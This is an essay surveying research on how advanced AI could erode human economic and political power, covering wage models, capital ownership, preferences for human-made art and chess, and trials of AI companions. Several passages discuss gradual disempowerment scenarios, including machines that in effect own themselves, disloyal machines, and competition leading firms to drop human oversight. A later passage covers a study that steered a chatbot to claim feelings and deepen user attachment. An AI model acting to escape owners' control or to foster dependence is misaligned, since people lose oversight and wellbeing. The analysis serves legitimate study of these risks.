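Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural version of relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before. In some ways these peoples' cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they have little influence over the states they live in.

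The best evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens matters comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little tax revenue. Their governments can buy the loyalty of soldiers and elites and ignore everyone else. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a state needed its citizens can last after it needs them less. Norway is only a partial test, because it still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to staff its schools, courts and army.

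### Losses that feed one another

If companies stopped needing workers, voters could in principle tax the companies, and public opinion could turn against them. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why this might fail. One is that companies can also influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. Each success would bring in more money for the next campaign.

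A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Suppose a state taxes automated companies and pays every citizen an income. This restores people's purchasing power, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it. The state no longer has to keep them productive, and it can threaten to stop the payments. If citizens respond by making the state more democratic, whoever shapes public opinion gains more control over the state, and machines may be shaping public opinion by then.

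The same incentives apply everywhere. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human planners and officers may fall behind its rivals. People who want an affectionate companion have their own reasons to choose a machine. These pressures all come from the machines' usefulness, so they grow as the machines improve.

Kulveit and colleagues argue carefully for the pressure to adopt machines and for the links between institutions. Other parts of their case are closer to assumptions, including that machines will become better than people at almost everything, even companionship and governing, and that institutions' implicit dependence on people has done more than votes and laws to keep them serving people. They admit that the importance of this dependence is hard to see because nobody has lived without it, but for the same reason nobody has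 measured it. They cite Alexander's post for the possibility that some machines will in effect own themselves, though the post is speculation that Alexander did not expect to come true.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least secure. People would go hungry only if machines bid up the price of land or energy, as Moravec expected, or if companies stopped supplying something people need. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible because human flourishing takes substantial resources by global standards. Those resources would be less substantial by the standards of a civilisation that had spread through the solar system.

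### What happens to wages

Restrepo (2025) uses a mathematical model in *We Won't be Missed* to examine what happens to pay when machines can do every kind of work. He assumes computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of food and energy production. He calls other work supplementary if its quantity can stay fixed while everything else expands, with examples including crafts, literature and hospitality.

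The supply of human skill is fixed in the model, so people alone can't supply ever more bottleneck work. Machines must eventually take part in all of it, although people may keep working alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Before automation, people and machines made each other more productive, but afterward their contributions just add up. A worker whose job would take 100 units of computing power earns 100A, because that is what those units would produce elsewhere.

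This is the same wage ceiling, but it stays above zero because the computers that could replace the worker have other uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this result to the old comparison between people and ants. A superior being might still trade with ants, since doing their work itself would take time away from its own.

Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H is 100 and Q is 50, workers receive two-thirds of all income. If Q grows to 5,000, they receive 2 per cent, although their wages haven't changed. Restrepo puts the present capacity of all computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. But he cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations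 per second, which would reduce the human share to less than one part in 10^26. These figures are very rough because a machine might need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before automation. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they had always produced. If they could earn more there, moving them would raise the economy's output. But a competitive market already maximizes output, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

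The proof covers only total pay, so people whose skills were scarce can still earn less when a machine learns their last remaining task. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A community without AI would need land and would have to outbid the machine economy for it, as Moravec's wheat farmers would. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. That is true of people as a group, but it doesn't help tenants, who would pay the higher rent.

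In Restrepo's model, people could suffer relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in the automated economy "we would not be missed". Nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers, and the model doesn't determine who that would be.

### Who ends up owning the machines

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, begin with who owns capital today. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which is of little use in automated production. Private companies, which ordinary savers can rarely buy into, held 19 per cent of American corporate capital,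 up from 8 per cent in 2000.

The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For American income before redistribution it is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Since some people would save more and the rich would probably earn higher returns, they expect the coefficient to keep rising.

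They also expect families to put more money into trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly, since a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Charitable foundations could grow too. American law generally requires them to pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. Alexander couldn't see why a rich person would finance a loop that served nobody. A family trust that reinvests nearly everything for centuries comes close to such a loop, and its founder might set it up out of concern for his descendants.

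In June 2026, Patel discussed such owners with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could take Meta's profits as dividends and spend them, but prefers to have the company build data centres. A few owners like this, human or machine, could come to dominate demand because their wealth would grow fastest. Imas replied that the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. Patel thought they did so because they were going to die, and a trust or a machine does not have to die.

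Such an economy could keep growing after workers had lost their wages. Imas argued that output would fall only if the owners reached a fixed limit on what they wanted to buy and also stopped investing. Official figures for national output, which includes consumption and investment, might not be very informative. Trammell noted that whether a self-owning machine's spending counted might depend on whether statisticians treated the machine as a person.

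### Would loyal machines and property law be enough?

If only humans could own property, courts enforced this, and every machine did what its owner wanted, humans would own all the wealth the machines created, however little their own work was worth. People without property would need help, but voters could provide it. On this view, gradual disempowerment requires either machines that disobey their owners or a breakdown of the law.

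Trammell and Patel defend much of this position. They expect people to keep owning the capital, and they think democracy could survive after human labour had lost most of its value. Redistribution should become easier in one respect, because the state would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that political power can come from the ability to destroy as well as the ability to produce. Technology may spread the ability to destroy widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, and a society would have to find a safe way to turn that ability into a say over the law. They compare this task to going to the gym, which people took up after their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

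A commenter writing as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied below the essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to keep fewer people and watch them closely. The commenter also argued that the state would stop needing human soldiers and officials at about the same time as the economy stopped needing human workers. This reply is convincing, and human violence is a poor foundation for democracy. Trammell has since moved closer to the commenter's view on another point, saying in the interview with Patel that reserving jobs such as judge and legislator for humans was probably temporary, because AI-run political systems would tend to outcompete the rest if they were much more efficient.

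The commenter's argument about ownership is weaker. It relies on an essay by Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth. New kinds of capital appeared, and the old owners did not know which to buy. Machines would know this better than human investors. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, who could legally own factories. A machine that knows which shares to buy enriches its owner unless it can legally buy them for itself. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on ownership by machines among their remedies, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

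The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. One such assumption is that courts will work. Owners who can't follow what their companies do may still receive dividends, as most people with a pension fund do today. But they depend on judges, police and auditors to make sure they are paid, and in this future most of those may be machines.

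Kulveit and colleagues argue that loyal machines would not remove the problem either, because each could follow its instructions while the whole system moved away from what people wanted. Suppose ten companies each spend 5 per cent of their revenue on human oversight, which all their owners would like to keep. A loyal machine correctly tells its owner that dropping the oversight would let the company undercut the other nine. Once all ten have dropped it, none has an advantage, and the owners have lost control of the industry.

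Loyal machines could also help the ten owners reach an agreement and check that everyone kept it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, along with better tools for collective bargaining. Loyalty therefore matters more than their conclusion suggests. Owners with loyal machines would still have to cooperate, which they might manage, but even an agreement would not protect them if the machines were disloyal.

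Finally, the commenter objects that economists treat people's wants as fixed. If machines shape culture, they also shape what owners ask their loyal machines to do and what voters ask of the state. Neither property nor elections protect against this, since both only help people get what they have come to want.

### Machines as customers in 2026

Software already buys a lot from other software. Automated auctions sell advertising space while a web page loads, trading programs exchange shares, and stock-control systems reorder goods before a shelf is empty. Nearly all of these chains of transactions still end with a human customer or owner. The advertiser hopes somebody will buy a pair of shoes, and many of the shares belong to people saving for retirement.

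The closed loop of steel and robots doesn't exist yet, even in the industry that makes the machines. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that in a sense nothing had yet been completely automated, because people still did much of the work further up the supply chain. For American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income once the whole chain is included. Imas added that the employment rate for people of prime working age was the highest it had been, except for a peak in 2000.

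Imas also mentioned stories of companies that push their staff to use as many AI tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) as possible. He worried that firms might do this, or even lay people off, mainly to look up to date. Such spending can serve a target that no customer cares about, much like the distortions in Alexander's long supply chains. For now, human investors bear the cost and can stop it.

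## Chess, handmade goods and machine art: what buyers pay for when machines do it better

Even if people keep their money, human workers will keep their customers only if enough buyers still want human work when a machine's is better or cheaper. Thompson expects that enough will. Chess is the longest-running test of this, because machines have played it better than any human for about twenty years.

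### Chess after the engines

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Today a free program on a phone can beat any human player. Chess ratings give a rough idea of the gap. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points a game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The best humans have ratings a little above 2,800, and the best engines have ratings of about 3,600. A gap of 800 points gives the human one point in every 101 games. This is only indicative, because humans and engines have separate rating lists.

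Human chess has still grown. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, though many are idle. The pandemic and a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy helped. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju of India took the world title from Ding Liren of China in a match with a prize fund of $2.5 million. Engines have their own tournaments, such as the Top Chess Engine Championship, which streams games of a higher standard than any in that match. Its followers are mostly enthusiasts and programmers, and winning brings little except prestige.

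People who watch human chess online often see an engine's evaluation beside the board. It shows them at once when a champion has blundered, which makes the game more exciting. They don't switch to watching the engine, because they want to see two people under pressure.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for human workers, since nobody needs chess moves for anything outside the game. Someone sending a parcel across a city will choose a van over a runner, but may also pay to watch a marathon. Better machines don't threaten human work when customers are paying for the human effort, but in most jobs they are paying for the result.

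Even a popular game gives few people a living. The prize fund of the 2024 match comes to two and a half cents for each of those 100 million accounts. Most players pay to play, through subscriptions, entry fees and lessons, and only a few earn a good income from tournaments.

Organisers also ban phones and search players to make sure that the humans choose their own moves. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, points out that mistakes suggest a human player and near-perfect moves suggest a computer. But a program can be designed to make mistakes, and people who train with computers may come to play like them. He also recalls the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess machine built in 1770 with a human player hidden inside. It amazed audiences because they thought a machine was playing, and part of the attraction was how rare such a machine would have been at the time.

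### How much work a taste for people can support

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs call a job "nostalgic" if a machine could do it but people keep it because customers prefer a human.

Let s be the share of all spending that humans do, and let h be the fraction of their spending that goes on things they want a person to make or do. If machines have no such preference, human labour earns at most

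s × h

of the total. If humans do 20 per cent of all spending and devote 25 per cent of it to human work, human labour earns 5 per cent.

People can't escape this limit by passing the same money round among singers, cooks and teachers. As Moravec pointed out, some of it goes to the machine economy, which doesn't spend it on human work.

Suppose people receive $15 trillion a year from property and transfers, and spend everything they get. A quarter of it, $3.75 trillion, goes to human workers, who spend a quarter of that on other human workers, and so on. The payments add up to $5 trillion in wages, which brings total human spending to $20 trillion. If the share spent on human work rises to a half, the same $15 trillion supports $15 trillion in wages. But even if people strongly prefer human work, wages fall to nothing when income from property and transfers does, unless people buy nothing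 at all from machines.

The 5 per cent is also a little too high, because human work usually needs machine-made inputs. Part of the price of a concert ticket pays for the hall and the electricity. If half the money people spend on human work goes on such inputs, human labour earns 2.5 per cent of the total.

A small share of a very large economy can be a good income. Workers now receive about 60 per cent of American output. If output grew twentyfold, 5 per cent of it would be about one and two-thirds times total pay today. Whether that would be enough to live on depends on the price of land and energy. If humans' share of spending then fell from 20 per cent to 2, human labour would earn half a per cent of output, even if people's tastes hadn't changed.

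### Will richer people buy more human work?

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that h will rise as people get richer. He expects growth in what he calls the relational sector, goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and craft. His example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making to cut costs, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

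Imas starts with farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors, while changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. He also notes that in 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

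Imas also thinks people want things partly because others can't have them. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Because this desire depends on others going without, general prosperity doesn't satisfy it.

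Trammell replied below the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they still spend almost none of their income on performers. He told Patel to imagine someone in medieval Mongolia, who knows about horses, yogurt, yurts and singers, predicting what would happen once machines made everything that wasn't intrinsically human. He might expect his descendants to have all the yogurt they could eat and to spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead found many new things to buy. Imas accepts that if machines keep inventing new goods quickly enough, labour's share could fall to zero.

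Trammell has the stronger case on the size of h. Most of Imas's figures come from services that machines can't yet provide. People hire nurses because no robot can do the job, so the nearly 50 million Americans in these sectors don't show how many buyers would choose a human over an equally good machine. Goods that machines already make well are better evidence, and the human part is small for those goods. Imas answers that factory-made shirts and chairs replaced handmade ones when most households could afford nothing better, and that people may go back to handmade ones as they get richer. But an ordinary family today is far richer than its great-grandparents and still buys hardly any handmade shirts.

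Imas is more persuasive about jobs in which a person does one part of the work. A machine might fill in a doctor's forms and choose the treatment, while patients pay extra for a human to give them the diagnosis and comfort them. Many more jobs could survive in this form than one would guess from examples like singers and potters. To find out how many, he says, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for a service with and without a person doing each task, and hardly anyone has collected such data.

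Thompson, in Stratechery, hopes that people might go back to building beautiful things if AI makes human labour cheap again. Medieval builders could put thousands of person-years into a cathedral because labour was cheap. Machines then made workers more productive, and their time became too expensive to spend on carving. Cheap labour helped, but the masons also had patrons who could pay them. A new cathedral would need patrons who have enough property to keep the carvers alive and who prefer their carving to a robot's.

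### What people like when they can't see the maker

These forecasts conflate blind preference with the label effect, but experiments can separate them. Blind preference is what people like when they aren't told who made it. The label effect is how their ratings change once they believe a human or a machine made it.

In one experiment from a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had 696 people rate ten poems, five by human poets and five by AI, on fourteen qualities. Of these people, 230 were not told who wrote the poems and, after rating each one, guessed whether it was by a human or AI. The AI poems scored higher. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the guesses in *Beauty Is Human* and found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on the seven-point quality scale. Porter and Machery suggested that ordinary readers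 liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. If so, the result partly reflects how much experience the readers had with poetry.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), expert writers with degrees in creative writing competed with three AI systems to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The judges were 28 readers with the same kind of degree and a group of college-educated general readers, and none of them knew which passages were written by AI. When an AI system had been further trained on an author's books, both groups preferred its passages to the experts', the general readers by a wider margin. AI-detection software flagged 97 per cent of the passages produced by ordinary prompting but only 3 per cent of those from the specially trained systems.

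*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes how writers reacted when they learned that they had preferred an AI passage. Some questioned their own standards of good writing, others stressed how differently humans and machines write, and many said they could no longer tell good AI writing from human writing.

Humans may still have an advantage in longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared a professional translation and an AI translation of an 8,000-word book excerpt. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgements when reading closely. When they read straight through, 19 of 30 preferred it, a majority that could be due to chance. They often found the AI version readable and had trouble identifying it as AI.

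In a widely reported 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, the pollster Ipsos played three songs to each of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97 per cent failed to label all three correctly as AI or human. Someone guessing at random would fail seven times in eight. The survey did not measure which songs people enjoyed. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment on enjoyment, using pop and electronic dance songs, in which listeners were on average more willing to hear the AI songs again than the human ones.

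The largest of these tests began in 2024, when Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. More than 11,000 people tried to pick out the human ones, and the median participant got 60 per cent right. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who also named a favourite and judged who had made it. People said a human had made their favourite 76.6 per cent of the time, while those who had chosen a different favourite said so of the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for the AI-made ones.

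It isn't clear whether people liked a picture more because they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because it moved them. Even among those with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those with the most positive opinion. In every group, between a third and two-fifths of respondents chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

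### What the label changes

Experimenters measure the label effect by showing everyone the same work and varying only what they say about its origin. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises one such experiment, in which 565 people rated the same paintings. They rated the paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the experimenters presented them as AI-made.

The effect isn't always this clear. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, both written by AI. Each person saw a human author's name, an AI's name or no author. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI's and 4.37 with none, differences that could be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and responses varied with people's attitudes to AI. Those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend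 a story with the AI's name on it, while enthusiasts showed little or no such reluctance.

The labels did strongly change what readers assumed about effort. Readers who saw the human name typically guessed the story had taken 148 minutes to write, while those who saw the AI's name guessed 6. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, and this held even among those who knew an AI had written it.

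Columbia Business School reports experiments in which people valued human art more highly when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nothing reminded them of AI. In another study, described by MIT Sloan, people favoured content they knew a human had made but showed no aversion to AI content. If these results hold outside the laboratory, an abundance of machine art could raise the price of some human art, as Thompson predicts, provided buyers can tell the two apart.

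### Does the preference survive when people have to pay?

Readers can say that a story lacks authenticity without giving anything up, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured how much money and time people would sacrifice to finish one. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half learned that an AI had written it, while the rest believed it was by the author Jason Brown. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid the drawn price and read on. Under this rule, people have no reason to offer more or less than the ending is worth to them.

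People who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. Yet on average they offered only 0.2 cents less, about 1 per cent, and almost the same amount of work. Even the 36.6 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing did not measurably do so.

This is good evidence that complaints about AI writing needn't reduce sales, but the participants were already halfway through a story and wanted to know how it ended, which may have mattered more than who wrote it. They also made their choices in private and for very small sums, and nobody had to choose between a human story and an AI one.

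Other experiments have found an effect on what people will pay. In Friedrichsen and colleagues' music experiment, people were less willing to pay for a song, and less keen to hear it again, once they knew it was AI-made. Pop listeners accounted for most of the change. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, labelling tracks as AI-made had not lowered people's ratings. Who made the music may matter more to pop fans than to dance music listeners.

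Imas and his colleague Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-made print by 21 per cent. The smaller figure is uncertain, because Imas later told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints. He also said that participants paid real money and valued a unique human print much more than a unique AI one. His explanation is that people see anything an AI makes as something it could always make again.

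The label effect therefore seems to persist when buyers have to pay for some things, but not for others. It is strongest for a unique object that the buyer will own and weakest for the next few pages of a story. Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an experiment that could test this more directly by auctioning artworks and mugs with poems on them, and telling only some bidders whether a human or an AI made them. If the pattern holds, human painters and potters have better prospects than people who write thrillers or background music, but far more people make a living from the second kind of work than from selling unique objects.

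### When buyers can't check

A preference for human work doesn't help human workers if sellers can pass off machine work as human. Suppose a buyer values a human drawing at $100 and an AI drawing at $5, but can't tell them apart. If half the drawings on sale are AI-made, a drawing is worth $52.50 to her on average. An artist who needs $60 to cover her time stops selling. The proportion of AI drawings then rises, which lowers what buyers will pay and drives out more artists. Human drawings can disappear even though every buyer would have paid for one.

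Sellers can prevent this if they can prove where their work came from. Arielli expects buyers to rely increasingly on certificates and records of how something was made. Appearance is a poor guide. He cites an Australian photography contest that disqualified a real photograph because it looked too perfect. A live concert or a portrait painted in front of the sitter is easier to verify than a file. Verification is also easier for chess organisers in a playing hall, where they can watch players' hands and pockets, than online.

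Streaming weakens the buyer's preference in another way. Friedrichsen and colleagues report that streaming services took in $20.4 billion in 2024 and passed about 70 per cent to artists and their labels, in proportion to how often people played their songs. A million songs played once each therefore earn as much in total as one song played a million times. If AI songs got a tenth of all plays, they would take about $1.4 billion a year from human musicians, even if most subscribers would have chosen a human and hadn't noticed the songs were made by AI.

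That has not happened yet. In November 2025 Deezer said it received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new uploads, but that they accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of plays. It judged that up to 70 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties. In those cases machines were making music for other machines to play, much as in Alexander's closed loop, except that human subscribers were paying for it.

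### The object or the act

Whether the label effect is a prejudice depends on what is worth valuing in art. The critic Clive Bell argued in 1914 that a person needs no knowledge of life to appreciate a painting, only a sense of form, colour and three-dimensional space. On this view, it doesn't matter who or what made a picture. A machine that paints better pictures therefore adds beauty to the world, and someone who enjoys a picture less after learning that a machine made it is making a mistake.

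The philosopher Denis Dutton argued that a work of art is also a performance, which people judge as a person's achievement. His view explains why forgery matters. In 1937 experts hailed a newly found painting of Christ at Emmaus as a masterpiece by Vermeer. Its reputation collapsed after Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it, although the painting itself hadn't changed. Both painters were human, and the dispute is much older than AI. Bertram (2026), in *A note on the threat to art from AI*, gives a similar reason for caring about Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, which he sees as the result of a particular life and its struggles. A reader who recognises her own grief in a novel may likewise be glad that somebody else has felt it, and a machine that has never grieved can't offer her that.

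Those who would judge a work by the object alone can point to the blind tests, where people loved AI pictures and their enjoyment did not depend on any actual human struggle. They can also point to the guesses about effort in Todasco and Cesare's experiment. A story's text is the same whether it took six minutes or two hours to write. On this view, readers who like it less because it was written quickly are judging something other than the story.

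Defenders of the act can reply that people often value things for their history, and nobody thinks they are confused to do so. Parents keep a child's drawing for reasons that have little to do with its quality, and most wouldn't trade it for a perfect copy. A chess fan who learns that a player got the moves of a brilliant game from a hidden phone has good reason to stop admiring the player.

Both sides seem to be right about different ratings. Learning that an AI wrote a story gives a reader good reason to think it less authentic and its author less admirable, but much less reason to think its scenes less atmospheric or, with a painting, the colours less beautiful. Yet in Abel and Johnson's experiment, the label had some of its largest effects on ratings of both authenticity and atmosphere. The label effect probably combines a reasonable interest in the act of making with a tendency to let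 that interest affect every other rating.

Buyers who value the act of making something don't always favour humans, either. In 2024 Sotheby's sold a portrait of Alan Turing by the humanoid robot Ai-Da for $1.08 million. The buyer was presumably paying for an early example of a robot's work, and later robot portraits are unlikely to fetch as much. As with the Mechanical Turk, machine work can attract a premium while it is rare.

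### Whether art needs its lesser artists

Bertram at first took comfort from the idea that people value the act of making art, but then changed his mind. He starts from Marx's contrast between Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm makes silk, and a hack writer in Leipzig who produced books to order. AI threatens the hack, because most people who buy a lamp or a rug from IKEA don't care who designed it. But great artists usually come from a larger community of teachers, critics, dealers and less successful artists. If the less successful artists can't earn a living, fewer people will enrol at art schools and the schools may close, which would leave a few great artists as isolated oddities.

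One of his readers, who had known a cabinet-maker, thought the same had already happened to that trade. Some people will always want handmade bookcases, but cheap and reasonably good furniture can leave too few customers to keep the trade going. Another reader, who draws webcomics as a hobby, was less worried about creativity. He said thousands of people like him had never expected to earn money from their work, with or without AI, and would carry on.

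Chess suggests that hobbyists can sustain an activity that machines do better. Its clubs, coaches and junior tournaments still produce champions, although nearly everyone in them plays worse than a chess program on a phone. They survive because weak players enjoy the game and pay to take part. Young illustrators may also go on drawing for pleasure, but many have learned their trade on book covers and advertisements, and the customers for those mostly want a picture, whoever or whatever makes it. How much an art form loses when such jobs disappear depends on how much training and money it needs. Poets have seldom made a living from their poems, so poetry may lose little. An orchestra needs dozens of players who have practised for years, and few people could reach that standard in their spare time.

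## AI companions and what users prefer

People want company for its own sake, as they do art, and machines now compete to provide it. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist largely for this, but many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Companion users know they are choosing a machine, unlike the readers and listeners in the blind tests. Their behaviour is therefore closer to preferred replacement, provided they could have talked to a person instead.

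### How many people use them

Surveys give very different figures, mainly because their questions differ. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, which asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots "for companionship" and, separately, "for emotional support or advice". In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) combined companionship, social interaction and emotional support in a single question about the past year. Kirk and several colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The British adults they asked had signed up for a chatbot trial, so they may have been more interested in AI than most.

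The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that advises families and recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Its survey defined the term for the teenagers who took part, but Robb, a researcher there, told Education Week (2025) that some might still have counted ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) describes Pew's questions to teenagers, which were about particular uses of AI and produced much lower figures.

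| Source | People | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teenagers, April and May 2025 | AI companions, at least once | 72% (over half at least a few times a month) |
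| Silberling, on Pew's figures | US teenagers | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Silberling, on Pew's figures | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |

Use of chatbots for companionship falls with age. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 7 per cent of Americans under 30 use them this way, compared with 1 per cent of the oldest group.

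Common Sense Media also found that about one in three teenagers find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends, according to its summary, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports from the same survey that 67 per cent find them less satisfying. The two figures add up to about 100 per cent, which leaves no room for teenagers who have never used a companion, so they probably describe only users. If so, a little under a quarter of all teenagers find these conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. Four-fifths of users still spend more time with real friends than with companions.

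### What happens when researchers assign people a chatbot

Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had talked to one had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 in a control group. The researchers measured loneliness right after the chat, so the result doesn't show whether the relief lasted.

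OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a way of talking to it (typing, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of subject (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better than not using one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

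The assigned conditions made little difference. People who used either voice ended up less lonely than people who typed, and those given personal subjects ended up lonelier than those who could choose, but only by a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Even these differences are doubtful, because the analysis adjusted for how long people talked each day, which the assignment itself had affected (4.4 minutes for typing, 6.2 for the expressive voice). Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo part of the benefit of randomising. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, another abstract of the same trial, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

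In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, but a trial this small could have missed a modest effect. Participants who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends.

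Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's warmth changes its effects on users. Their 2,028 British participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions joked, claimed feelings and took an interest in the user, while others were formal and distant. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

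Yet people with the warm versions became more attached. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot. Warmth had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

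We can learn little from these trials about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average participant talked for just over five minutes a day, which is hardly enough to displace a friendship, and the heaviest user talked for less than half an hour.

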